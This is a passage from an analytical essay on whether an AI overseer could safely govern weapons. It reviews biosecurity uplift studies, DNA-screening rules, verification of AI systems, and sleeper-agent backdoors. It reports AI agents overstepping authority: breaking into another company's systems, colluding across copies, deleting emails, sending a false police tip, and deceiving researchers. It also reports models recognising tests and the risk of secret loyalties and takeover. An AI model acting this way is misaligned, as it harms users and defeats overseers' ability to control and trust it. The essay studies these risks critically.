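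In 2025 both companies acted on a possibility. Anthropic went further in its share filing of October 2026, stating that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking such weapons, as quoted by Sputnik. A company that sells shares has a legal reason to describe every risk fully, so the wording may be stronger than Anthropic's scientists would have chosen, but it is hard to read as only a precaution.

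The companies' tests have also become more ambitious. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the biology tests that OpenAI published with a model in November 2026. In one, the model had to predict the results of unpublished experiments, but the test used only 21 results from seven academics. In another, an outside firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. Neither test directly measures whether a person could make a weapon with the model's help, so the company still has to decide what level of ability is too dangerous.

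### The laboratory trial

How much refusals matter depends on how much help a model could give without them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had hardly any laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease.

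Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The trial could have missed a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but successes were so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

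The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that limits would have to prevent, not how well limits work. If perfect refusals brought everybody back to the internet-only success rate, they would prevent about 30% of successes if the AI had multiplied that rate by 1.4, and about 62% if it had multiplied it by 2.62. If the AI had multiplied it by 0.74, refusals would increase successes, because the AI would have been slowing people down. Preventing a third of successes justifies annoying a few thousand users a day, but an overseer that prevented only a third of attacks would be a failure.

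Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where the researchers could compare them. When asked about the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for good or harm. The study had only 57 participants and the percentage is self-reported, but it suggests that models' refusals in mid-2025 rarely hindered users.

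One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs "tacit knowledge", which people gain through hands-on practice and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They re-examined the laboratory trial's records for one task in which participants first had to choose their materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants with AI as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

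The mistakes often came from the models' wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. As of late November 2026 nobody had published one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard. They base this on expert judgement from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on measurement. But the attackers in the anthrax and sarin cases weren't novices, and the trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help someone who already has the skills.

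### Open models, vaccine researchers and physical materials

All of the safeguards depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the company's classifiers and account checks, and can retrain it to remove any limits they don't want. More developers publish their weights in China, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that this makes model-level safeguards harder to rely on there.

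Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that gap holds, a closed model's refusals delay a determined person by a few months, until an open model can answer the same question. The value of a refusal then depends on what people do during the delay, as it does with the lock on a warhead.

Before publishing a model, developers can still test how dangerous it could become or filter its training data. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a version of its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous in biology as possible, found that it fell short of the company's "High" threshold, and released the original model. The same year, EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model knew little about the subject and was hard to retrain on it. Filtering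 resembles withholding the core of a bomb, and it protects a published model against misuse better than refusals do. But filtering is voluntary, and a single developer who doesn't do it can make the knowledge available.

Refusing harmless people is a greater problem for biology than for bombs. Someone who is denied a nuclear device loses very little, but if a model refuses to help a laboratory that is developing a vaccine, people may die of the disease. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

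An average error rate hides how often a classifier wrongly refuses biologists, because wrongful refusals aren't spread evenly across users. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of all conversations, and 0.1% of all conversations are about defending people against dangerous pathogens. If every refusal falls in that group, the classifier blocks half of those conversations, even though its published error rate is only 0.05%. To reveal this, a company would have to publish the rate for biologists separately, but the figures for Anthropic's first classifiers come from a random sample of ordinary users.

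A refusal also limits only what the model tells people. It doesn't stop them from using textbooks, skilled accomplices or material they already have, and it doesn't restrain a model that acts beyond its authority. The people who made Aum Shinrikyo's sarin had science degrees and didn't use a chatbot. This gap matters less for nuclear weapons, because the core is so hard to make, but biological weapons have no comparable ingredient.

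Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, think that no single safeguard can stop a person from using AI to develop a weapon. They propose four layers of safeguards, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists as restricting access, screening the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Refusals by AI systems are part of the first layer. For biology, screening the ingredients largely means checking who orders synthetic DNA.

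### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA can order it from a company or make it on site with a benchtop machine. Many companies have voluntarily screened orders for years. They compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and then fill, delay or reject the order. Unlike an AI model's refusal to answer, screening applies to a physical product, so a person who learned everything from an open model would still face it.

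In the United States the check is now compulsory for some buyers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, which replaced a framework from 2024 and will take full effect in October 2027. Its main terms, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, are these:

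1. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
2. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order above a very short length, report the orders they flag and keep records for at least eight years.
3. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised.
4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests the screening programs by attacking them.
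5. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and for up to five years afterwards, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The rule for benchtop machines is the closest thing in law to the Sysop's "illegal operation" error. The laboratory owns the machine, but the machine won't carry out a forbidden command, as long as the screening program recognises the sequence. The loss of funding is only a deterrent, and it works best on universities, which have a lot of funding to lose.

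The policy doesn't cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money, so they can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports on American biosecurity experts who mostly welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped suppliers would start screening all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule applies only to new benchtop machines, and only in the United States. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

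A later president could also change it, because it is executive policy. Two bills would extend screening to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. Neither bill had become law by late November 2026, and NTI hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

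Surprisingly few of the businesses involved seem to object to a legal duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking for one, according to one of the organisers in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have something to gain, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. DNA companies that already screen have to compete with cheaper ones that don't, and the AI companies would pass part of the burden of preventing misuse to others.

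An American law would still apply only within the United States. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that foreign companies may adopt American standards without a treaty because they want to sell in the American market. That gives them reason to screen American orders, but not necessarily others.

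Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say that by 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while honest buyers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous sequence, 28% of suppliers would still let it through. That is far short of what an overseer of contagious weapons would need. It would still be much better than an unscreened market, because a would-be attacker would run some risk of detection with every order.

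### Rules, exceptions and audits

Someone would have to write the rules for an overseer that permits some weapons and forbids others, and AI companies currently write their own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, along with its rules for reviewing and redacting risk reports. A company may have good reasons to revise its early thresholds, since they were guesses about abilities that no model yet had. But the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the revision. The rules for DNA, by contrast, come from a government that ultimately answers to voters, and a public agency maintains the list of dangerous sequences.

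Exceptions mostly go to organisations. OpenAI limits its special access programme to selected institutions and reviews their safety and security controls before admitting them. A private person like the applicant would have no obvious way to qualify. Limiting access to institutions is practical because they can supervise their staff and have reputations to lose. However, if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker worked for the kind of institution that would get access. Any exception would therefore have to include checks on the individuals who use it for as long as they have it.

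Nobody outside the companies has a general right to inspect the safeguards. The most informative published figures come from the developers, who also choose the tests. OpenAI let an outside firm run one of its biology tests. In Anthropic's report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews one risk assessment, so that review is not independent. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026 to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports funding of £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so as much as two-thirds of the lab's money could come from companies whose models it studies. NIST's tests of DNA screening programs would be more independent, if Congress funds them.

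Auditors of these limits also can't publish everything they find. Monrad and colleagues want public reports to stay vague enough that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. Reporting an overseer's weaknesses would pose a similar problem, because the applicant's neighbours would want to know about them and so would anyone planning to exploit them.

Researchers who found a weakness in DNA-order screening software in 2025 handled it sensibly. The companies that make the software had sent out fixes before the paper appeared in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. By the time the public learned about the weakness, it was of little use to an attacker whose supplier had installed the fix. This approach works for software that somebody keeps up to date, but not for an open model with a faulty safeguard,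 because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

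## Whether the overseer itself can be trusted and checked

The weakness in the DNA-screening software did little harm, because screening is one check among several and an attacker who got an order past it would still have had most of the work to do. People's safety would depend much more on an overseer that held the cores for 10,000 nuclear devices. Even if the applicant's neighbours were satisfied that she is honest, that her device is standard and that its core is missing, they might still not know whether to trust the system that has the core.

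### Four separate claims

To rely on the overseer, the neighbours have to accept four claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

| Claim | How it could be false | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's rules are right | It obeys a rule that lets people keep a pathogen, and the pathogen escapes | Argument, experience and public debate |
| It follows its rules | It releases a core that the rules told it to keep | Tests, records and study of how the system works inside |
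| Nobody can seize or alter it | A government secretly exempts its own weapons | Repeated attempts to break in, and guards from several countries |
| Outsiders can confirm all this | Everything is in order, but only the operator's word supports it | Inspectors who don't depend on the operator |

Most research on agreements about AI concerns whether developers follow the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect check would not show whether the rules achieve their purpose. Inspectors could prove that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, but the model might still be dangerous. Similarly, the overseer could prove that it had released cores only to people who passed its screening, but the screening might have missed the people it was meant to stop.

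Protecting the overseer from capture also makes it harder to correct. If nobody can change its rules, nobody can seize control by rewriting them, but any bad rule is permanent. If its makers can change the rules quickly, anybody can bribe or threaten them into making a harmful change. A compromise would be to allow a change only when several rival governments agree, and to publish it a year before it takes effect. Publication wouldn't stop a bad change, but it would give people a year to fight it.

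### One fault behind ten thousand locks

Suppose each of 10,000 owners would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing a device in a given year, and the overseer's screening and locks cut this to 1 in 100 million. The many-owners formula then gives about a 1% chance of at least one misuse per century.

That figure leaves out the risk that the overseer itself fails. All 10,000 locks depend on it, so a single fault could disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the overseer fails catastrophically once in 1,000 years on average, the chance that it gets through a century without such a failure is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%.

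| Source of risk | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 owners | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| The overseer | 1 in 1,000 | About 9.5% |
| Both together | About 1 in 900 | About 10.4% |

Even if every owner became perfectly safe, the total risk would fall only from 10.4% to 9.5%, so better locks and screening would help little until the overseer improves. To add no more risk than the owners do, the overseer could fail at most once in 10,000 years.

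The table understates the difference, because an owner who defeats her lock has one device, while one overseer failure could release many. If each failure released only 100 of the 10,000 devices, the overseer would release an average of 1,000 devices every 10,000 years, and the owners would misuse one.

A week's outage of the overseer would matter only if the owners had complete bombs, and even then the chance that somebody set one off would be about 2% at their old rate of misuse. It would be more serious if the overseer handed out cores that it should have kept, or obeyed somebody who had no right to command it. Withholding the cores is the best protection against the owners, but it makes these failures worse because the overseer then holds all the cores.

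It would take about 3,000 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the overseer fails no more than once in 1,000 years. Running 3,000 copies for one year would give the same total running time, but the copies would share any hidden flaw, and that year would probably not include a once-a-century event, such as a coup in the country where the overseer's computers are.

### Sharing the authority

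One remedy is to build two overseers and release a core only if both agree. If each fails in 1 year out of 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same year about once in a million years, a 0.01% chance per century. This assumes that somebody notices and repairs a failed system within the year. If nobody notices, a failed system stays failed, and the chance that both fail within a century rises to about 0.9%.

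It is also hard to ensure that the systems fail independently. Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects both systems, such as a faulty chip that both use. Then they fail together once in 10,000 years, or about a 1% chance per century. Adding a third system would hardly help if the same cause affected it too.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. When the researchers ran every version on a million test cases, most were very reliable, but several failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. This happened because the students had found the same cases difficult, not because they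 had copied from each other.

AI models have more in common than the students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Copies of the same model are the worst choice for overseeing one another. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A plan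 that relied on these agents to make 1,200 separate judgements would have got something closer to a single shared judgement.

Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A clever argument might persuade two AI systems and the official who supervises them, but it can't open a steel door. Two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to make the same corrupt bargain, so each could hold part of the key to the vault. If nine governments held parts and any five could open it, five corrupt governments could release a nuclear core and five stubborn ones could block every release. If all nine parts were needed, one honest government would be enough to protect everybody. One stubborn government could also stop every test, but losing private nuclear tests in a desert would be a small loss.

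The same rule would be dangerous in an emergency. If a thief is cutting into the applicant's device, waiting for nine governments could use up the whole intervention margin. One system acting alone should therefore be able to lock a device or send guards to it, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Actions that could kill somebody need more consent. Some devices that monitor AI chips could also shut the chips down, so Baker and colleagues similarly want several parties to approve any enforcement.

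Human consent helps most when people have time to think. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. A panel approving a planned test would have weeks, much longer than Petrov or the Patriot crew had.

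Human approval can also become a habit. From 1979 to 2012, the American court that approves secret surveillance rejected 11 of about 34,000 government applications. Officials say they fix weak applications before the court rules, which may explain much of this. But if a human panel approved 99.97% of an AI overseer's decisions, it would also be unclear whether the panel was really checking them, and the panel would mostly know only what the overseer had shown it.

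### What outsiders can verify about an AI

Inspectors have to know that the system they examined is the one in charge of the weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the inspection into examining the right model, keeping the examination secure for both sides, and using tests that measure something useful.

Making sure that inspectors examine the right model is the easiest of these. Software can reduce a model's weights to a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a weight. A secure enclave like the one in Duddu and He's experiments could sign the fingerprint during the inspection and again whenever the overseer makes a decision. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. They also say that the science of testing AI models is still at an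 early stage, so inspectors may confirm they have the right model and still learn little about it.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for large AI projects. Three are the whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies that would also help to find hidden data centres. The other three monitor the chips:

1. Security features inside the AI chips record what the chips do.
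2. Devices on the cables between chips copy the data that passes through.
3. Sensors measure things like power use, and trusted computers check that the figures fit the declared work.

They regard the layers as largely independent, and think that any one of them alone, if fully developed, could verify compliance. If each layer missed one violation in five and their failures were unrelated, all six together would miss about 1 in 16,000. But people could probably get around the three hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, and the other three depend on staff who may be loyal to the cheat. Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They are more hopeful about physical access, since inspectors inside a data centre can often do the job of technology that doesn't exist yet. Access would be easier to arrange for an overseer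 than for a secret AI project, because everybody would know where the overseer was and its operators could let rival governments station people there permanently.

All of this helps establish which program is running on which chips, but predicting what the program will do is harder. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, has made progress, though its findings aren't yet conclusive. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

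The applicant's neighbours would probably be in the same position as the team that failed, without access to the overseer's weights. Giving them the weights would help them check the overseer, but a copy of it is also what an attacker would most want. Trusted inspectors could study the weights in a guarded room, but everybody else would then have to trust the inspectors.

Someone could also plant a hidden instruction during training. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe computer code when their instructions said the year was 2023, and code with security holes when they said it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and training on examples meant to provoke it taught the models to hide it better. An overseer with a trigger like this could guard every core for 20 years and then release them all on a signal.

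### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators' tests missed this for years. Researchers in West Virginia came across it when they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them.

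Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use without anyone programming them to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of one set of safety tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Good results may therefore partly reflect the model recognizing that it is being tested.

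Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light because outsiders measured the cars in normal driving. Most of an overseer's work, such as refusing to release cores, would be easy to watch in the same way, but its most important decisions would hardly ever come up. For example, nobody would know whether it would refuse an illegal order from a president until a president gave one. Inspectors could stage such an order, but they would have to convince a system that could read the news and would judge the order more likely to be staged than real.

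The physical parts of the arrangement are easier to check. If the overseer keeps 10,000 cores in vaults, inspectors from several countries can count them every day with their own instruments and cameras, without having to understand the neural network. The inspectors couldn't predict from this what the overseer will do next, but they would quickly discover an unauthorised release.

### Agents that went beyond their permission

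The best evidence on whether today's AI systems stay within their authority comes from agents. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had behaved properly for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the agent condensed the material. The agent started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes this incident and an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, whose agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs.

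If the overseer made 10,000 decisions a year, one catastrophic error in 1,000 years would mean one in 10 million decisions. The agents' 19.2% rate is almost two million times higher. This comparison overstates the risk, since an unauthorised step in a test is rarely a catastrophe, and a system that could only approve or refuse requests would have far fewer ways to overstep. Still, small improvements to today's agents would not close the gap.

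The Hugging Face break-in is a better guide to how such a failure might look from outside. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. The intervention margin was therefore about minus six days, even before allowing any time to respond. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing. OpenAI described the behaviour as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

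Other agents built on OpenAI's models entered US government websites and an Australian health database without permission, and the company apologised for how it had handled the Australian case. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* adds that OpenAI had found no theft of private data in the incidents it had examined. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions, as Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had not run them. The company suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist instructions that attackers hide in text.

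In late September 2026, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

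This is encouraging in one respect, since tests found the fault and the company acted on them even though this was somewhat to its disadvantage. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and no outsider could have confirmed any of it. The persistence OpenAI wanted from the model also seems to have been part of the problem. An overseer would need persistence too, because thieves and smugglers would put obstacles in its way.

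Newer models aren't reliably better behaved, either. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra kept to more safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, then did worse on some measures. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. It attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, because they come from different tests. Anybody who certified an overseer would have to decide which tests counted and repeat them after every update.

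None of these agents had anything to do with weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe closer simulations, in which language models played national leaders. All five models in a 2024 study escalated conflicts, and in rare runs most of them turned to violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike. The models were given only a written scenario and may have treated it as fiction, so this is weak evidence about a real launch. It is still a good reason not to give a language model the launch button and rely on instructions to restrain it.

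Outsiders learn about incidents involving AI agents late and in little detail. The security company Manifold counted 59 public cases, between July 2025 and September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the reports gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Cross cites a survey by another security company, Salt Security, in which nearly half of security and technology professionals knew of or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Both companies sell protection against such incidents, but if the survey is even roughly right, most incidents never become public. An overseer's operator would have even stronger reasons not to disclose them.

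### The power to disarm everyone else

Whoever controlled the overseer could misuse it even if it worked perfectly. He could have it ignore his own weapons while it went on blocking all the others, and he would never need to order it to attack. The 10,000 owners would notice nothing until he made his first demand, when every weapon that might have deterred him would be locked.

People have often escaped from tyrants because the tyrant's own soldiers changed sides, as the Romanian army did in December 1989. An AI that reliably obeyed its master would never change sides, but a less obedient one might be no better. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax, the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect, and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

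The overseer could serve the company that built it, the government whose territory holds its computers, a hacker, or any engineer with access to its training. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that people inside an AI project could give its systems secret loyalties and later use them to seize power. Anthropic's experiment with hidden triggers suggests that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety training. Even a rival government that thought none of these people were wicked would have reason to distrust the overseer, because someone wicked might replace them.

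The result might also be permanent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay on historical analogies for advanced AI, argues that a more capable newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and locks in a system that the others can't undo. In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least that long. He added that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The 5% is a guess, but the worry is sound, because past dictatorships faced rivals abroad and successors at home, and whoever controlled the overseer might face neither.

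### Replies

Yudkowsky replied in 2001 that people fear power because the only powerful minds they have known were human. To explain why humans abuse power, he imagined four people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks, and nobody supports him. The second promises only to do as well as anybody else, which gives people little reason to choose him. The third sincerely but wrongly believes that he would rule for the good of the tribe and far better than the others. The fourth lies about wanting the perks, but the others are good at catching liars. The tribe follows the third man, who has deceived himself, so evolution favours people who seek power and sincerely believe they do it for others. An AI wouldn't have this evolutionary history. Yudkowsky concluded that a Friendly AI should acquire as much power as it could as quickly as possible, but only if humans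 are the only minds that power corrupts.

That condition looks doubtful now. Yudkowsky expected programmers to design an AI's goals deliberately. Developers instead train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of ambition and self-justification, and then reward them for completing tasks. A system can also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack broke into another company mainly to find out how their test was scored.

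Even if Yudkowsky was right about AI minds, his reply only addresses an overseer that turns bad by itself. A human who controls the overseer has the psychology he described.

Giving the overseer a narrow mandate would limit how much anyone controlling it could gain. It could hold cores and operate locks, but have no police, drones or access to ordinary cameras. The cores could be kept in vaults in several countries under different guards, so that nobody who captured the software would get them all. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing the AI to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

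Mandates tend to grow, though. In 2008 the council in Poole, an English seaside town, used a surveillance law best known for its use against terrorism and serious crime to follow a family for about three weeks, to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance had been unlawful. A narrow mandate would give people less reason to fear the overseer's power, but it would also limit the protection the overseer could provide. It couldn't search for undeclared weapons, because that requires wide powers to watch people and enter property.

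The remaining reply is that unsupervised weapons are dangerous too. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war between states is 1 in 200 per year, far below what Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban crisis alone might suggest. The chance of at least one war in a century is then about 39%. An overseer that prevented every such war but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would have a 9.5% chance of failing over the same period. Anyone who finds these numbers plausible has a strong reason to accept some risk of tyranny, though the numbers are guesses and the two disasters differ.

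But this argument supports an overseer that keeps weapons from being used, and hardly supports one that also issues permits for them, because the 10,000 private devices it would guard wouldn't exist without those permits. The applicant can't cite the danger of other people's weapons as a reason to have her own.

### Mistakes, appeals and shutdown

Even a well-run overseer would sometimes act against innocent people. If it wrongly concluded each year that 1 owner in 1,000 was planning misuse, then with 10,000 owners it would act against ten innocent people a year, alongside about one real attempt. Keeping a device locked while an inspector visits would take up an afternoon for each of them, but sending armed police might get someone killed, as could have happened after the false tip in Philadelphia. The overseer should therefore take reversible steps first and leave force to people who can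 question its reasons.

Decisions based on secret evidence are hard to appeal. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that this had violated his right to defend himself. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it took Kadi off the list in October 2012. An overseer that acted on a secret detection method would put people in the same position, unless an independent reviewer could see the method and the evidence on their behalf.

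Appeal judges also need limits, because a corrupt one could otherwise order the release of a core. They could be allowed to return a seized device or award compensation, while only the nine governments could release a core.

After the Hugging Face attack, several US banks restricted what their own AI agents could access, moved passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and planned how to keep operating if they had to switch an agent off, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). An overseer's off switch should likewise be outside the overseer's control, and people should practise using it, because Yue didn't discover that hers was broken until she needed it.

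In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed an automatic shutdown for a self-improving AI. The AI counts the improvements it has made since a programmer last approved its work. If it normally makes 1,000 a day, it stops improving itself and calls the programmers when the count reaches 50,000, and it shuts down at 51,000. An overseer could count its decisions in the same way and stop releasing cores if outside inspectors fell behind in reviewing those decisions. Yudkowsky regarded the counter as makeshift, because an AI that understands its own code may notice the mechanism and remove it. Once an AI can do that, he thought, the safeguard works only if the AI itself has reasons to want it.

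Switching the overseer off must leave the weapons locked. This would be simple if it only held the cores, since the vaults would stay shut and human guards could take over while the owners' devices remained harmless. One or two of the nine governments could then be enough to order a shutdown, because a needless one would only delay somebody's test. An overseer that also searched for hidden weapons would be much harder to switch off safely, because anybody who had one would wait for the shutdown or try to cause it. Human inspectors and police would have to keep working alongside it, at considerable expense, to be ready to take over.

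## Comparison with non-proliferation treaties and export controls

Since the 1940s, governments have tried to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction without AI, mostly by agreeing that few countries and no private persons should have them. Inspectors and police already enforce these rules, and they would still be needed in case an AI overseer failed. Under the rules, nobody has to judge whether private applicants are honest, because all are refused. An AI overseer would have to improve on this system, which has a record of more than fifty years.

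### The nuclear bargain

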